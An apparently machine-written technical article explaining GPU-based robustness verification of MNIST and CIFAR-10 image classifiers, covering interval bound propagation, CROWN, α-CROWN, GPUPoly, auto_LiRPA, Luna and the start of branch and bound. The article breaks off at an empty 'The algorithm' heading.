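# Verifying the robustness of MNIST and CIFAR-10 image classifiers on GPUs

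## What it means to verify an image classifier

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves over a whole range of inputs. An image classifier is a network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. The property to be proved is usually robustness, which means that a small change to a picture does not change the classifier's answer. Networks that score well on ordinary tests often lack robustness. Someone who knows a network's weights can compute a change, too slight for a person to notice, that turns a correct answer into a confident wrong one. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given picture.

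MNIST and CIFAR-10, two small collections of labelled images, are the usual test material. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with one class for each digit from 0 to 9. A classifier receives each image as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), the form used in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018). CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Each collection has a test set of 10,000 images.

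### The robustness property

A classifier for either dataset ends in ten scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Write f_j(x) for the score of class j on image x, and y for the correct class. The margin over a rival class j is f_y(x) − f_j(x), so ten classes give nine margins. For a radius ε, the robustness property reads:

for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and every class j ≠ y, f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0.

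The ℓ∞ norm ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. All pixel values may change at once, each by up to ε in either direction, so the allowed images fill a box centred on x, with 784 dimensions for MNIST or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) also requires every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1, which makes the box smaller if any value in x is within ε of 0 or 1.

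Verification thus means finding the lowest value that each margin takes anywhere in the box, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) states it as this minimisation problem. If all nine minima are positive, no attack within the radius can succeed. If one is negative, the image at which it occurs is a counterexample. To prove that a margin stays positive, a verifier only needs a positive lower bound, such as 0.2 when the true minimum is 0.7.

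The property is local, so a proof for one image of a handwritten 7 does not apply to any other image of a 7. It also does not cover slight rotations or shifts of the digit, because these can turn individual pixels from black to white.

Most published results use radii of 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The fractions are used because computers store the brightness of each colour as a level from 0 to 255. A radius of 2/255 (about 0.008) permits a shift of two levels, which hardly anyone would notice even with the pictures side by side. At 8/255 (about 0.031), the worst case looks like faint grain in smooth areas such as sky. The MNIST radii are far larger. At 0.1, the black background can take on a dark grey speckle. At 0.3, the speckle is obvious and white strokes can fade to a brightness of 0.7, but a person still reads the digit easily because the core of a stroke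 stays much brighter than the background. The radius has to stay below 0.5, because at 0.5 every picture can become the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then be safe on pictures of two different classes.

These figures are for pixel values between 0 and 1, the scale that *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) specifies for its own figures. Some software rescales pixels before the first layer, in which case the radius must be rescaled the same way.

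### Why the exact problem is combinatorial

Verifiers analyze the structure of the network because there are too many allowed images to test one by one. Even counting only images with standard 8-bit pixel values, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 5^3072 variants within 2/255, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

Most networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, with fixed weights, and adds a constant to get z. If z is positive, the neuron is active and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. The network is linear except for this choice between z and zero at each neuron.

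Within a small box of images, many ReLU neurons are either active for every image or inactive for every image. For example, a neuron might compute z = x₁ − x₂ + 0.05 from two pixels that both equal 0.5. At radius 0.02, z lies between 0.01 and 0.09, so the neuron is active for every allowed image, and Tjeng and colleagues call it stably active. At radius 0.1, z ranges from −0.15 to 0.25, so the neuron is unstable. A verifier can replace the ReLU with the identity if the neuron is stably active and with zero if it is stably inactive, but an unstable neuron leaves both cases to consider.

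Once every unstable neuron has a fixed case, the network is linear on the images that fit those cases. The smallest margin among those images can then be found with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. The difficulty is that k unstable neurons can have up to 2^k activation patterns, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about 1.3 × 10^30 for a hundred.

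Complexity theory suggests that no method can remove this obstacle entirely. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the published proofs in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They argue that if a counterexample exists, a list of the active neurons is enough to confirm this in polynomial time, because fixing which neurons are active leaves only a linear program to solve. A ReLU network can also encode any formula of 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true and false values that satisfy a set of three-part clauses, so a fast general verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Verification remains NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

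Unless P = NP, the theorem therefore rules out any algorithm that settles every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. It concerns the worst case, and the networks in its proof encode logical formulas, which a classifier trained to read digits need not resemble. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of the annual competition use such encodings to test whether tools answer correctly. Katz and colleagues already observed that their search could ignore many ReLUs.

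In measurements by Tjeng and colleagues, total network size was a poor guide to verification difficulty, and the number of possibly unstable neurons was a much better one. They verified two MNIST networks of identical design, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at radius 0.1. One, trained with a method that optimises provable bounds, had on average 121 possibly unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify. The other, trained on adversarial examples, had 546 and took 136 seconds. A third network had only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them possibly unstable, and took 312 seconds. Difficulty also depends on how many rival classes simple bounds can eliminate before the main search. They eliminated between six and seven of the nine rivals in the fastest case and none in the slowest.

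### Attacks, proofs and timeouts

An attack looks for a counterexample without examining the whole box. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from an image in the box, computes which direction of change in each pixel lowers the margin, changes each pixel slightly in that direction, moves any pixel that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats. A counterexample is conclusive because anyone can run the network on the altered image and check the answer, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) explains that attacks handle one input at a time and so can never exhaust the space.

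PGD can miss adversarial images even on small networks. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 on which PGD failed at radius 0.1 after 200 steps from each of ten starting points, while an exhaustive search found an image within that radius that the network classifies as a 2. Such misses become more common as the radius grows. Tjeng and colleagues tested one MNIST design, training a separate network for each radius. At radius 0.1, PGD gave an error under attack of 4.11%, compared with an exact value of 4.38%. At radius 0.4, PGD gave 39.22%, compared with an exact value of 48.98%.

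A verifier is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds, though floating-point rounding can weaken this guarantee. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches the right answer, whether a proof or a counterexample. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes incomplete verifiers as typically sound but unable to settle every instance. They enclose the network's possible outputs in a larger, simpler shape. If the whole shape is safe, so is the network. If part of the shape is unsafe, the network may still be safe, because that part may contain no output the network can produce.

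Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that more time lets it settle more cases. The competition of Ladner and colleagues accordingly defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit together. The property is either proved, refuted by a counterexample, or left undecided, most often because of a timeout. In result files, "unsat" often means proved and "sat" means refuted, because the file format describes the counterexample and the tool reports whether one can exist.

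A count of solved instances can mislead because it combines proofs and refutations. König ran three GPU verifiers on 25 CIFAR-10 ReLU networks from the literature, with 100 images per network, at radius 0.012. At least one tool solved 2,364 of the 2,500 instances, but 2,262 were refutations and only 102 were proofs. On MNIST, with the same number of instances and radius, there were 128 refutations and 2,180 proofs.

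### The bracket around true robust accuracy

Ideally, we would know a network's true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that are actually safe within the radius. Attacks give an upper bound on this share, and proofs give a lower bound (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018, *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*).

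| What happens to the image | Images |
|---|---|
| The network misclassifies it without any change | 10 |
| The attack finds a counterexample | 15 |
| The verifier finds a counterexample that the attack missed | 5 |
| The verifier reaches its time limit | 10 |
| The verifier proves it safe | 60 |

Ordinary accuracy is 90%. The attack fails on 75 of the correctly classified images, so adversarial accuracy is 75%. Verified accuracy is 60%. True robust accuracy therefore lies between 60% and 75%, and the verifier lowers the upper bound to 70% by finding counterexamples for five images that the attack missed. The remaining 10% of images are undecided, and a better verifier or a longer time limit could prove them robust or find counterexamples.

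Low verified accuracy can mean that the network is fragile or that the verifier ran out of time. Xiao and colleagues trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples for radius 0.1 and could prove robustness for only 19% of a 100-image sample, with an hour allowed per image. That figure was a poor measure of the network's robustness. When they also penalised large weights in training and deleted the smallest ones, the verifier proved robustness for 89% of the test set with two minutes per image, and ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%.

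Undecided images can also make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues report tests at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One CIFAR-10 network reached a verified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% timeouts, and a wider version of it reached 60.28% with 14.33% timeouts. Counting the timeouts as robust gives upper limits of 72.62% and 74.61%. The narrower network has the higher verified accuracy, but the wider one could still be more robust.

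Verified accuracy counts the images proved safe at a fixed radius, but a verifier can also measure robustness for a single image. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is the image's minimum adversarial distortion. The verified radius is the largest radius within which the verifier can prove there are no adversarial examples, so it can't exceed that distance. A verifier can approach the distance by repeated halving. If it proves the image safe at 0.1 but fails at 0.2, it tries 0.15 next. With incomplete methods, the verified radius can fall far short of the true distance. On small MNIST networks that weren't specially trained for the verifier, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best lower bound from these methods was less than half the true distance.

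Verified accuracy cannot be calculated from an average verified radius. For example, two images with verified radii of 0.02 and 0.20 have an average radius of 0.11, but only the second counts toward verified accuracy at radius 0.1.

### How large the networks are

The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 had 300 ReLUs each. Two fully connected MNIST classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues tested were similar in size, with 400 and 500 ReLUs, while the smaller of their two plain convolutional designs had 4,804. The usual large test case today is CNN-7, which *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) describes as a seven-layer feedforward convolutional network. The largest of three designs in earlier work by Gowal and colleagues also has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and it has about 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10.

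For comparison, the table includes two classifiers built without verification in mind: a small network from *A Novel Intrinsic Measure of Data Separability* (2021) and the 32 × 32 image version of ResNet-18, a common residual network. Their counts follow from their layer sizes.

| Network | Images | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers (Tjeng and colleagues) | MNIST | 4,804 |
| Two convolutional layers (Gowal and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | about 8,300 |
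| Four convolutional layers (Gowal and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | about 47,000 |
| Ordinary small classifier, convolutional layers only | CIFAR-10 | about 98,000 |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | about 230,000 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | about 557,000 |

By this measure CNN-7 is larger than a simple everyday classifier and a little under half the size of ResNet-18. It differs from both more in how it is trained than in size. As early as 2017, Tjeng and colleagues ran a complete verifier on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, allowing perturbations of up to 8/255, and hit the time limit on only 0.31% of the images. But that network had been trained for provable bounds and misclassified 73% of the unaltered test set. Networks trained only against attacks are more accurate, but De Palma reports that verifiers still fail to certify them in a reasonable time.

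## Computing output bounds for a convolutional network on a GPU

Before a verifier tries any activation patterns, it computes a lower bound on each margin that holds for every image in the box. If all nine bounds are positive, the image is safe and the verifier can stop. Verifiers usually get these bounds by bound propagation, which carries lower and upper limits from the pixels through the layers to the scores. A complete verifier repeats this computation on every piece of a split problem, often thousands of times per image, so the bounds have to be tight and fast to compute.

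A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how the methods work and where they fail. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], a box of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂,

where m is the margin. The property m > 0 is true. If both neurons are active, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2. The true minimum of m is therefore 0.5, for example at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

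### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores one interval per neuron and nothing else. Take a linear layer z = Wh + b whose inputs h lie between limits l and u. Gowal and colleagues compute the limits of z from the centre μ and the half-width r of the input intervals:

μ = (u + l)/2, r = (u − l)/2

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r

μ′ − r′ ≤ z ≤ μ′ + r′

Here |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Working with centres and half-widths takes two matrix products instead of the four needed to work with the limits directly. A convolution is also a weighted sum with fixed weights, so the same formulas apply, with one convolution for the centres and another for the half-widths. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the limits after a ReLU are ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network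 twice.

In the example, every input has centre 0 and half-width 1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ get the interval [−2, 2], so after the ReLUs h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2]. IBP gives m a lower bound of 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which is too low to prove robustness. The bound is this low because the intervals ignore that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₁ and x₂. h₁ = 2 requires the input (1, 1) and h₂ = 2 requires (1, −1), so no input gives both.

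Gowal and colleagues remove one source of this error by merging the last linear layer with the margin, f_y − f_j. Suppose f_y = h₁ + 1 and f_j = h₁, with h₁ between 0 and 2. The margin is always 1, but bounding the two outputs separately gives f_y ≥ 1 and f_j ≤ 2, which only guarantees a margin of at least −1. Subtracting the two rows of weights first cancels h₁ and gives exactly 1.

### Linear bounds: CROWN and DeepPoly

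CROWN extends this cancellation to the whole network and bounds each margin by a linear function of the pixels. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced the method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). It is also widely called DeepPoly, and LeCates and Wu treat the two analyses as equivalent in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026).

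Linear layers need no approximation. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, CROWN encloses the bent graph between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be chosen freely. Replacing the exact function with a simpler region that contains it is called a relaxation. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). For u = 2, the gap is 1 when l = −2 and less than 0.1 when l = −0.1, so tighter limits on a neuron's input give a tighter relaxation.

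CROWN then works backwards from the margin m. At every stage it maintains a lower bound m ≥ A·v + d, where v contains the values at some layer, A is a row of coefficients and d is a constant.

1. At the last hidden layer, A contains the weights with which the neurons enter the margin.
2. To pass a ReLU layer, CROWN looks at the sign of each unstable neuron's coefficient. If A_i ≥ 0, a small output lowers the margin, so the lower line applies and A_i becomes α_i A_i. If A_i < 0, the upper line applies: d changes by −A_i u_i l_i/(u_i − l_i), and A_i becomes A_i u_i/(u_i − l_i). Coefficients of stably active neurons stay as they are, and those of stably inactive neurons become zero.
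3. To pass a linear layer z = Wh + b, CROWN adds A·b to d and replaces A with AW.
4. At the pixels, the lowest value over the box around image x is A·x + d − ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

If the box must also stay within the pixel range from 0 to 1, step 4 instead sets each pixel to its own lower limit when its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit when the coefficient is negative.

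In the example, A starts as (−1, −1) and d as 2.5. Both coefficients are negative, so we use the upper line z/2 + 1 for both neurons, which changes A to (−0.5, −0.5) and d to 0.5. Substituting x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ for the neurons' inputs cancels x₂ and leaves m ≥ 0.5 − x₁. The minimum over the box is −0.5, which is 1 higher than the IBP bound but still too low to prove the property, even though it is true.

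Step 2 requires bounds l and u for every unstable neuron. CROWN computes them layer by layer, starting from the input, by running the same backward pass from each of these neurons instead of from the margin. These passes account for most of CROWN's computation.

### Choosing the free slopes

The original CROWN uses a fixed rule for each lower slope α, setting it to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. The area between the lower line and the ReLU is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, and the rule minimizes this area. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On a seven-layer fully connected CIFAR-10 network, with a randomly chosen rival class for each image, CROWN's rule raised the average verified radius from Fast-Lin's 0.00134 to 0.00169, which is still less than a quarter of 2/255.

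Minimizing the relaxation's area at each neuron does not always give the tightest bound at the output. In the example, the upper bound on m uses the lower lines of both neurons. With u = |l| = 2, the rule sets α = 1 for each, and the backward pass gives m ≤ 2.5 − 2x₁, hence m ≤ 4.5. IBP gives m ≤ 2.5, which is exact. A proof does not need an upper bound on the margin, but any neuron whose output raises the margin loosens the lower bound in the same way.

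On some networks, CROWN's bounds are much looser than IBP's. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained four-layer convolutional networks to have tight IBP bounds, then verified them with both IBP and CROWN. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP gave a verified accuracy of 89.32% and CROWN only 34.74%. On CIFAR-10, IBP gave 41.25% and CROWN 39.17% at radius 2/255, and 26.66% and 17.32% at 8/255. A more elaborate relaxation therefore does not guarantee a tighter bound. DeepPoly implementations can avoid part of the problem by also computing a bound from the plain intervals at each layer during back-substitution and keeping the tightest one. In the example, this recovers m ≤ 2.5.

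α-CROWN removes the fixed rule and searches for good slopes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes of all unstable neurons as variables and solve

maximise over α, with every α_i in [0, 1]: the minimum over x in the box of L(x, α),

where L(x, α) is the linear lower bound that the backward pass produces. The inner minimum is the closed formula of step 4, so only α remains. The program computes how the bound changes with each slope, moves all slopes a little in the direction that tightens it, resets any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearest end, and repeats.

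For the upper bound in the example, the quantity to minimise is 2.5 + |α₁ + α₂| + |α₁ − α₂|. CROWN's slopes (1, 1) give 4.5. A gradient step of size 0.5 changes the slopes to (0.5, 0.5) and lowers the bound to 3.5. A second step changes them to (0, 0) and gives the exact value, 2.5.

The lower bound is valid even if gradient descent stops far from the best slopes. For any α between 0 and 1, αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative, so the line never rises above the ReLU. Worse slopes only make the bound looser, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps. Xu and colleagues used 100 steps for the first bound on an image and 10 for each later subproblem.

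### The limit of relaxing neurons one at a time

In the example, α-CROWN returns a lower bound of −0.5, the same as CROWN. Choosing better slopes does not help because both neurons enter the margin with negative weights, so the backward pass uses only their upper lines, whose slopes are fixed. The limits of −2 and 2 are already exact, so they cannot be tightened either.

A linear program has the same limitation. It can impose both lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, together with the upper line, which confines each pair (z, h) to a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a single ReLU between l and u. At the input (1, 0), both neurons receive z = 1 and output 1, but the triangle allows any output from 1 to 1.5. If both outputs are 1.5, the margin is −0.5.

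| Method | Lower bound on m | Upper bound on m |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| CROWN | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| α-CROWN | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Linear program, one triangle per neuron | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Exact range | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The error comes from treating the neurons separately. The relaxation allows each neuron to take the values z = 1, h = 1.5, which lie on the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2). No mixture of actual inputs gives both neurons these values at once, because x₁ + x₂ equals 2 only at (1, 1), where x₁ − x₂ is 0. Adding the joint constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 would settle the property immediately. Methods that relax several neurons together exist, but Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) note in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* that they typically require far more computation. Most current verifiers instead split the problem into cases, as the next section describes.

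In deeper networks, α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the linear program, even though both relax neurons one at a time. If the limits l and u of all neurons stay fixed, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's bound. But α-CROWN computes the limits in later layers with separate backward passes, each with its own slopes, and it can optimise all of these slopes together. Each gradient step may then shrink the triangles as well as improve the final bound. A linear-programming solver cannot do this, because the problem is no longer linear once l and u are variables. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu and colleagues plot one case in which the linear program starts out much tighter than CROWN with its fixed rule, but α-CROWN soon becomes tighter than the linear program. A new linear program built from the improved limits was slightly tighter still.

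### Why a GPU helps with propagation

Bound propagation runs fast on a GPU because it consists almost entirely of applying the same arithmetic to large blocks of numbers. In the backward pass, the coefficient rows for different margins, neurons and images can be stacked into one large matrix, so propagating them through a fully connected layer takes a single matrix product. Propagating them through a convolutional layer takes a transposed convolution, which spreads each coefficient back over the window of inputs that the filter covered. Deep-learning libraries already contain fast GPU code for this operation because training uses it to compute gradients. The ReLU step multiplies each coefficient by a slope that depends only on the coefficient's sign and the neuron's limits. α-CROWN computes the gradients for its optimization steps with the same libraries' automatic differentiation.

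Linear-programming solvers work differently. The simplex method, for example, moves from one corner of the allowed region to a neighbouring one, and each move depends on the result of the last. Two subproblems may need very different sequences of moves, so a GPU cannot easily solve hundreds of them in step. Xu and colleagues report that the existing verifiers built on the commercial solver Gurobi could use only one CPU core effectively. They estimate that optimising the slopes on a GPU is about 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

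*Fast and Complete* also separates the effect of the bounds from that of the hardware. It replaces the bounding step in a complete verifier based on linear programs, and tests the result on a GTX 1080 Ti with a small CIFAR-10 network of 3,172 ReLUs. On the easy set of properties, the original verifier took 522 seconds on average, while α-CROWN took 94 seconds, even with one subproblem at a time. Plain CROWN took 587 seconds with large batches of subproblems, so the parallel hardware did not speed up verification when the bounds were loose. α-CROWN was also much faster than the original on a single CPU core without a GPU. A good deal of the speed-up therefore comes from the algorithm needing less computation, as well as from the GPU.

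### What each method costs on convolutional layers

CROWN-IBP, named by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, is a compromise between IBP and full CROWN. It takes the bounds of all hidden neurons from IBP and runs the backward pass only once, from the margins. For ten classes the backward pass carries nine rows of coefficients, so the amount of computation grows with the number of classes rather than the number of hidden neurons. Full CROWN needs a row for every hidden neuron whose bounds it tightens. For m layers of n neurons each, Zhang, Weng and colleagues give its time complexity as O(m²n³), because passing n rows through a layer takes about n³ operations, each row passes through up to m layers, and a backward pass starts from each of the m layers.

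On CIFAR-10, the largest network of Gowal and colleagues has about 230,000 ReLUs. IBP is already exact for the 65,536 neurons in the first layer, which take the pixels directly as input. In the worst case, full CROWN needs a row for each of the roughly 164,000 neurons in the later layers, while CROWN-IBP needs only nine rows. Full CROWN can leave out neurons that are stably active or inactive, so the actual number of rows depends heavily on how the network was trained.

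| Method | Limits of hidden neurons | Rows in backward passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | intervals | none | about two forward passes |
| CROWN-IBP | intervals | 9 | grows with the number of classes |
| Full CROWN | backward passes | 9, plus up to 164,000 | grows with the number of unstable neurons |

Xu, Shi and colleagues timed the two less demanding methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, while training a CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 with four GTX 1080 Ti cards. One pass over the training images took 11.9 seconds without bounds, 22.2 with IBP and 56.1 with CROWN-IBP. Full CROWN is much more demanding, and *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that it used more than 12 GB of memory for one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network.

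CROWN-IBP is faster than CROWN, but its relaxations are looser. Suppose the quantity m from the example were the input of another ReLU in a longer network. IBP would give it the limits −1.5 and 2.5, so the largest error of its upper line would be 0.94. With CROWN's lower limit of −0.5, the largest error would fall to 0.42. The true value of m never drops below 0.5, so the neuron is stably active and needs no relaxation. In a deep network, such errors carry over into the limits of the next layer and grow in later layers.

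### GPUPoly: full DeepPoly bounds on a GPU in 2020

GPUPoly, first released as a preprint in 2020, showed that the full analysis could run on convolutional networks of realistic size. Müller, Serre and colleagues described it in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021). They wrote it in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs, and gained most of their speed from two observations.

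A neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a window of the layer before, so most coefficients in its row are zero. Passing back through a convolution with filter width f and stride s (the distance the filter moves between outputs) widens a window from w neurons to (w − 1)s + f. In the 230,000-ReLU network, a neuron in the fifth convolutional layer depends on windows of width 3, 5, 11 and 13 in the four layers below it, so its row has at most 13 × 13 × 64 = 10,816 nonzero coefficients among the 65,536 outputs of the first layer. GPUPoly stores only these windows, as small dense blocks that a GPU can multiply efficiently. The earlier CPU version used a sparse format that listed every coefficient with its position, which suits parallel hardware poorly.

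GPUPoly also avoids computing tighter bounds for stable neurons. It first runs IBP, drops the rows of all neurons that IBP shows to be stable, and packs the remaining rows together. During the backward pass, it checks for more stable neurons at intervals and drops their rows too. Dropping these rows does not change the final relaxations, because the relaxation of a stable neuron is exact.

Müller and colleagues tested 16 networks, five for MNIST and eleven for CIFAR-10, with between 3,010 and about 967,000 neurons. Of the 16, eleven had certified training, two had training on adversarial examples and three had ordinary training. They used a Tesla V100 GPU with 16 GB of memory and ran the CPU version of DeepPoly on a 14-core Xeon processor.

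Müller and colleagues compared the two programs on six networks, using 500 images for each. Both programs perform the same analysis, so they proved the same images safe. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 88,000 neurons, they proved 428 of 495 correctly classified images safe, and the median time fell from 271 seconds to 0.266 seconds. On a 230,000-neuron CIFAR-10 network from certified training, the median fell from 309 seconds to 4.54 milliseconds, a factor of about 68,000. For the three ordinarily trained networks, the medians imply speed-ups of roughly 900 to 1,900. The paper gives the speed-up for these networks as "up to 250x" in its text, which is inconsistent with its table.

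The gain over CROWN-IBP, which also ran on the GPU, was in the number of proofs. The next table gives results on the full test sets of 10,000 images. DiffAI is a certified training method.

| Network (neurons) | Training | Radius | Correctly classified | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly | Median time, GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (3,010) | ordinary | 8/255 | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 | 9.06 ms |
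| MNIST, convolutional (88,000) | ordinary | 8/255 | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 | 266 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional (48,000) | DiffAI | 0.3 | 9,703 | 5,312 | 8,809 | 0.54 ms |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (230,000) | DiffAI | 8/255 | 4,615 | 1,672 | 2,838 | 4.54 ms |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (230,000) | CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 7,082 | 5,450 | 5,588 | 12.3 ms |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (230,000) | CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 | 3.83 ms |

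CROWN-IBP took less than a millisecond per image on all of these networks. On the two CIFAR-10 networks trained with the same bounds, it proved nearly as many images safe as GPUPoly. But on one MNIST network trained that way, it proved only 4,071 images safe, compared with 7,122 for GPUPoly. It proved none safe on ordinarily trained networks, because the interval bounds became useless after a few layers.

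The training method also determined how long GPUPoly itself took. At radius 8/255, GPUPoly took a median of 16.9 milliseconds per image on a ResNet-18 trained with DiffAI. On a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples, it took a median of 397 seconds, even at the much smaller radius of 1/500. Almost every neuron in the DiffAI network was stable, so GPUPoly had few rows left to propagate. On networks from certified training, however, a minority of images took orders of magnitude longer than the median.

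### Current implementations: auto_LiRPA and Luna

GPUPoly's hand-written CUDA code does not compute gradients, so optimising slopes with it is awkward. The verifiers that later led the field build on auto_LiRPA, a Python library that Xu, Shi and colleagues released in 2020. auto_LiRPA takes a network written in PyTorch and derives the bound computation automatically, much as PyTorch derives gradients. Earlier programs needed new derivations for each type of network.

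Bounds are harder to compute for networks whose layers branch and rejoin, such as residual networks, because a layer's output can reach the margin along several paths. auto_LiRPA adds up the coefficients from all these paths, and it processes a layer only after every later layer that uses its output. Xu, Shi and colleagues proved that the resulting bounds are sound for any network without loops. Users can choose IBP, the backward pass with interval limits, or full backward bounds. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which LeCates and Wu list as the top two tools in VNN-COMP 2024 and 2025, now use the library to compute their bounds.

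Luna, which LeCates and Wu published in March 2026, is the first implementation of α-CROWN in C++. It offers IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN, runs on CPUs and GPUs, and accepts fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks. Like GPUPoly, it begins with IBP and runs backward passes only for neurons that IBP leaves unstable. It keeps separate slopes for each layer where a backward pass starts, and separate sets for the lower and upper output bounds, because the best slopes for one bound are often poor for the other.

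Joint optimisation adjusts the slopes to improve only the output bound, so a gradient step may loosen the limits of some hidden neurons, which can make more neurons unstable. Luna therefore stores the tightest limits found so far for each neuron and never uses looser ones. It still computes the gradient as if this correction were absent, because otherwise the slopes behind a temporarily loose limit would get no gradient and could not be improved.

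LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, giving each tool 20 gradient steps and a limit of 300 seconds. On an A100 GPU, both tools finished every instance, and Luna was usually two to three times as fast. On residual networks for CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, Luna averaged 13.3 seconds and auto_LiRPA 25.4, with equally wide bounds. With 40 CPU cores and no GPU, Luna finished 170 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and auto_LiRPA finished 100. On most of the other benchmarks, Luna's bounds were equal or slightly tighter.

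Part of Luna's advantage is its start-up time of 0.5 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA. This matters for a program that restarts the propagator for every image, but much less for one that loads a network once and then bounds thousands of subproblems. Using the GPU also adds overhead: on the small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Luna averaged 1.4 seconds on the CPU cores and 3.9 seconds on the A100, and auto_LiRPA was also slower on the GPU.

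Luna is so far an incomplete verifier, and LeCates and Wu are still integrating it into the complete verifier Marabou. Luna's code is faster but uses the same relaxation, so its bound on the two-neuron example would also be no tighter than −0.5.

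## Splitting the problem and bounding the parts in batches

The bound of −0.5 in the two-neuron example is negative even though no counterexample exists. Zhang and colleagues call this a false alarm in their 2025 work on search order. The usual remedy is branch and bound, in which the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, bounds each one, and splits again wherever the bound is still negative.

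Every split leaves fewer neurons to relax but adds cases, so verification time depends on how many cases the search needs and how long each bound takes. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes this trade-off on small networks, using a single CPU core. Its methods took longer on each case but needed far fewer cases because their bounds were tighter. GPU verifiers instead computed each bound so quickly that they could process many more cases.

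### The algorithm

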